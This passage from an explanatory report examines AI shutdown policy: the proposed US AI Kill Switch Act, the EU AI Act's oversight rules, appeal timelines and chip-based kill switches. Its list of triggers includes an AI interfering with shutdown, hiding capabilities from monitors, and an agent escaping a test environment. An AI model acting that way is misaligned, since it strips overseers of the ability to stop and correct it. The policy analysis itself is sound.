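The two power events show that backup systems can keep data centres running, but they were not attempts to shut down an AI. Nobody has tested how long a court would take, whether a utility would comply or whether an operator would turn off its own generators. The most common shutdowns may leave no public record, since a company that cancels an agent's access within minutes has little reason to announce it.

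### Laws that would require a stop

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the bill was still in committee in mid-September.

The bill's text, dated ten days before the bill was introduced, directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to remain able to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

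The initial definition covers companies that offer AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The Secretary could change this definition. As written, it would probably not cover the mid-sized company in the Brown paper's example. It might cover the developer of the original model, but that developer cannot stop the adapted agent.

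The Secretary could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown, after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- the system interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- it unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

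The bill's exclusion for testing could matter. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers supported their case by citing a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI models and arose from testing. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, but does not specify what happens when an agent escapes from it.

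The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for completing a shutdown. A company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out the order, and the government must then verify this. The bill doesn't explicitly require companies to practise shutdowns, though the Secretary could require drills in the detailed rules. Without drills, the first test of whether the "technical capability" works could be a full shutdown during an emergency.

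Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to make effective human oversight possible. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Amendments in 2026 postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

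Article 14 depends on the system having a suitable safe state. Doing nothing is usually safe for software that ranks job applicants, but halting a system that balances an electricity network could cause a blackout unless something else takes over. The article also does not guarantee a human-controlled state. These requirements do not apply yet, so there is no enforcement record to show how regulators will judge such cases.

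### Who may order a stop, and what else it would disable

The office of Rep. Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, published a supporter's statement that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Critics worry more about who would control a shutdown mechanism than about whether one should exist. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

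The bill addresses part of this objection. The Secretary decides, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking for reconsideration does not pause the order, and the Secretary has five days to reply. A company therefore cannot keep a dangerous system running by appealing, but a mistaken order could stay in force for days.

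A shutdown could also harm people not involved in the incident. TechRepublic raises the concern that businesses relying on a model could lose it without warning. The bill allows narrower measures, such as suspending one account, and directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. But a narrow order works only if someone knows which accounts the system is using. In the Brown paper's example, nobody has a complete list of the agent's credentials, so officials might have to choose between a stop that misses some of its activity and one that also cuts off innocent users.

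Companies usually notice a problem before the government does, but they may be reluctant to act. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", but that companies lack the incentive to use one because of the competitive and operational costs. The bill's largest fine, $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. These figures exclude damage to the company's reputation, which could lead it to shut the system down early or to hide the problem.

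Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building the stop into data-centre chips, so that they would work only while they kept receiving a signal from the authorities, perhaps every minute. Like the watchdogs described earlier, this would not require anyone to find the AI or get a command through to it. But every computer with such a chip would also depend on the signal. A broken transmitter could halt a hospital's software along with a dangerous agent, and anyone who gained control of the signal could shut those computers down deliberately.
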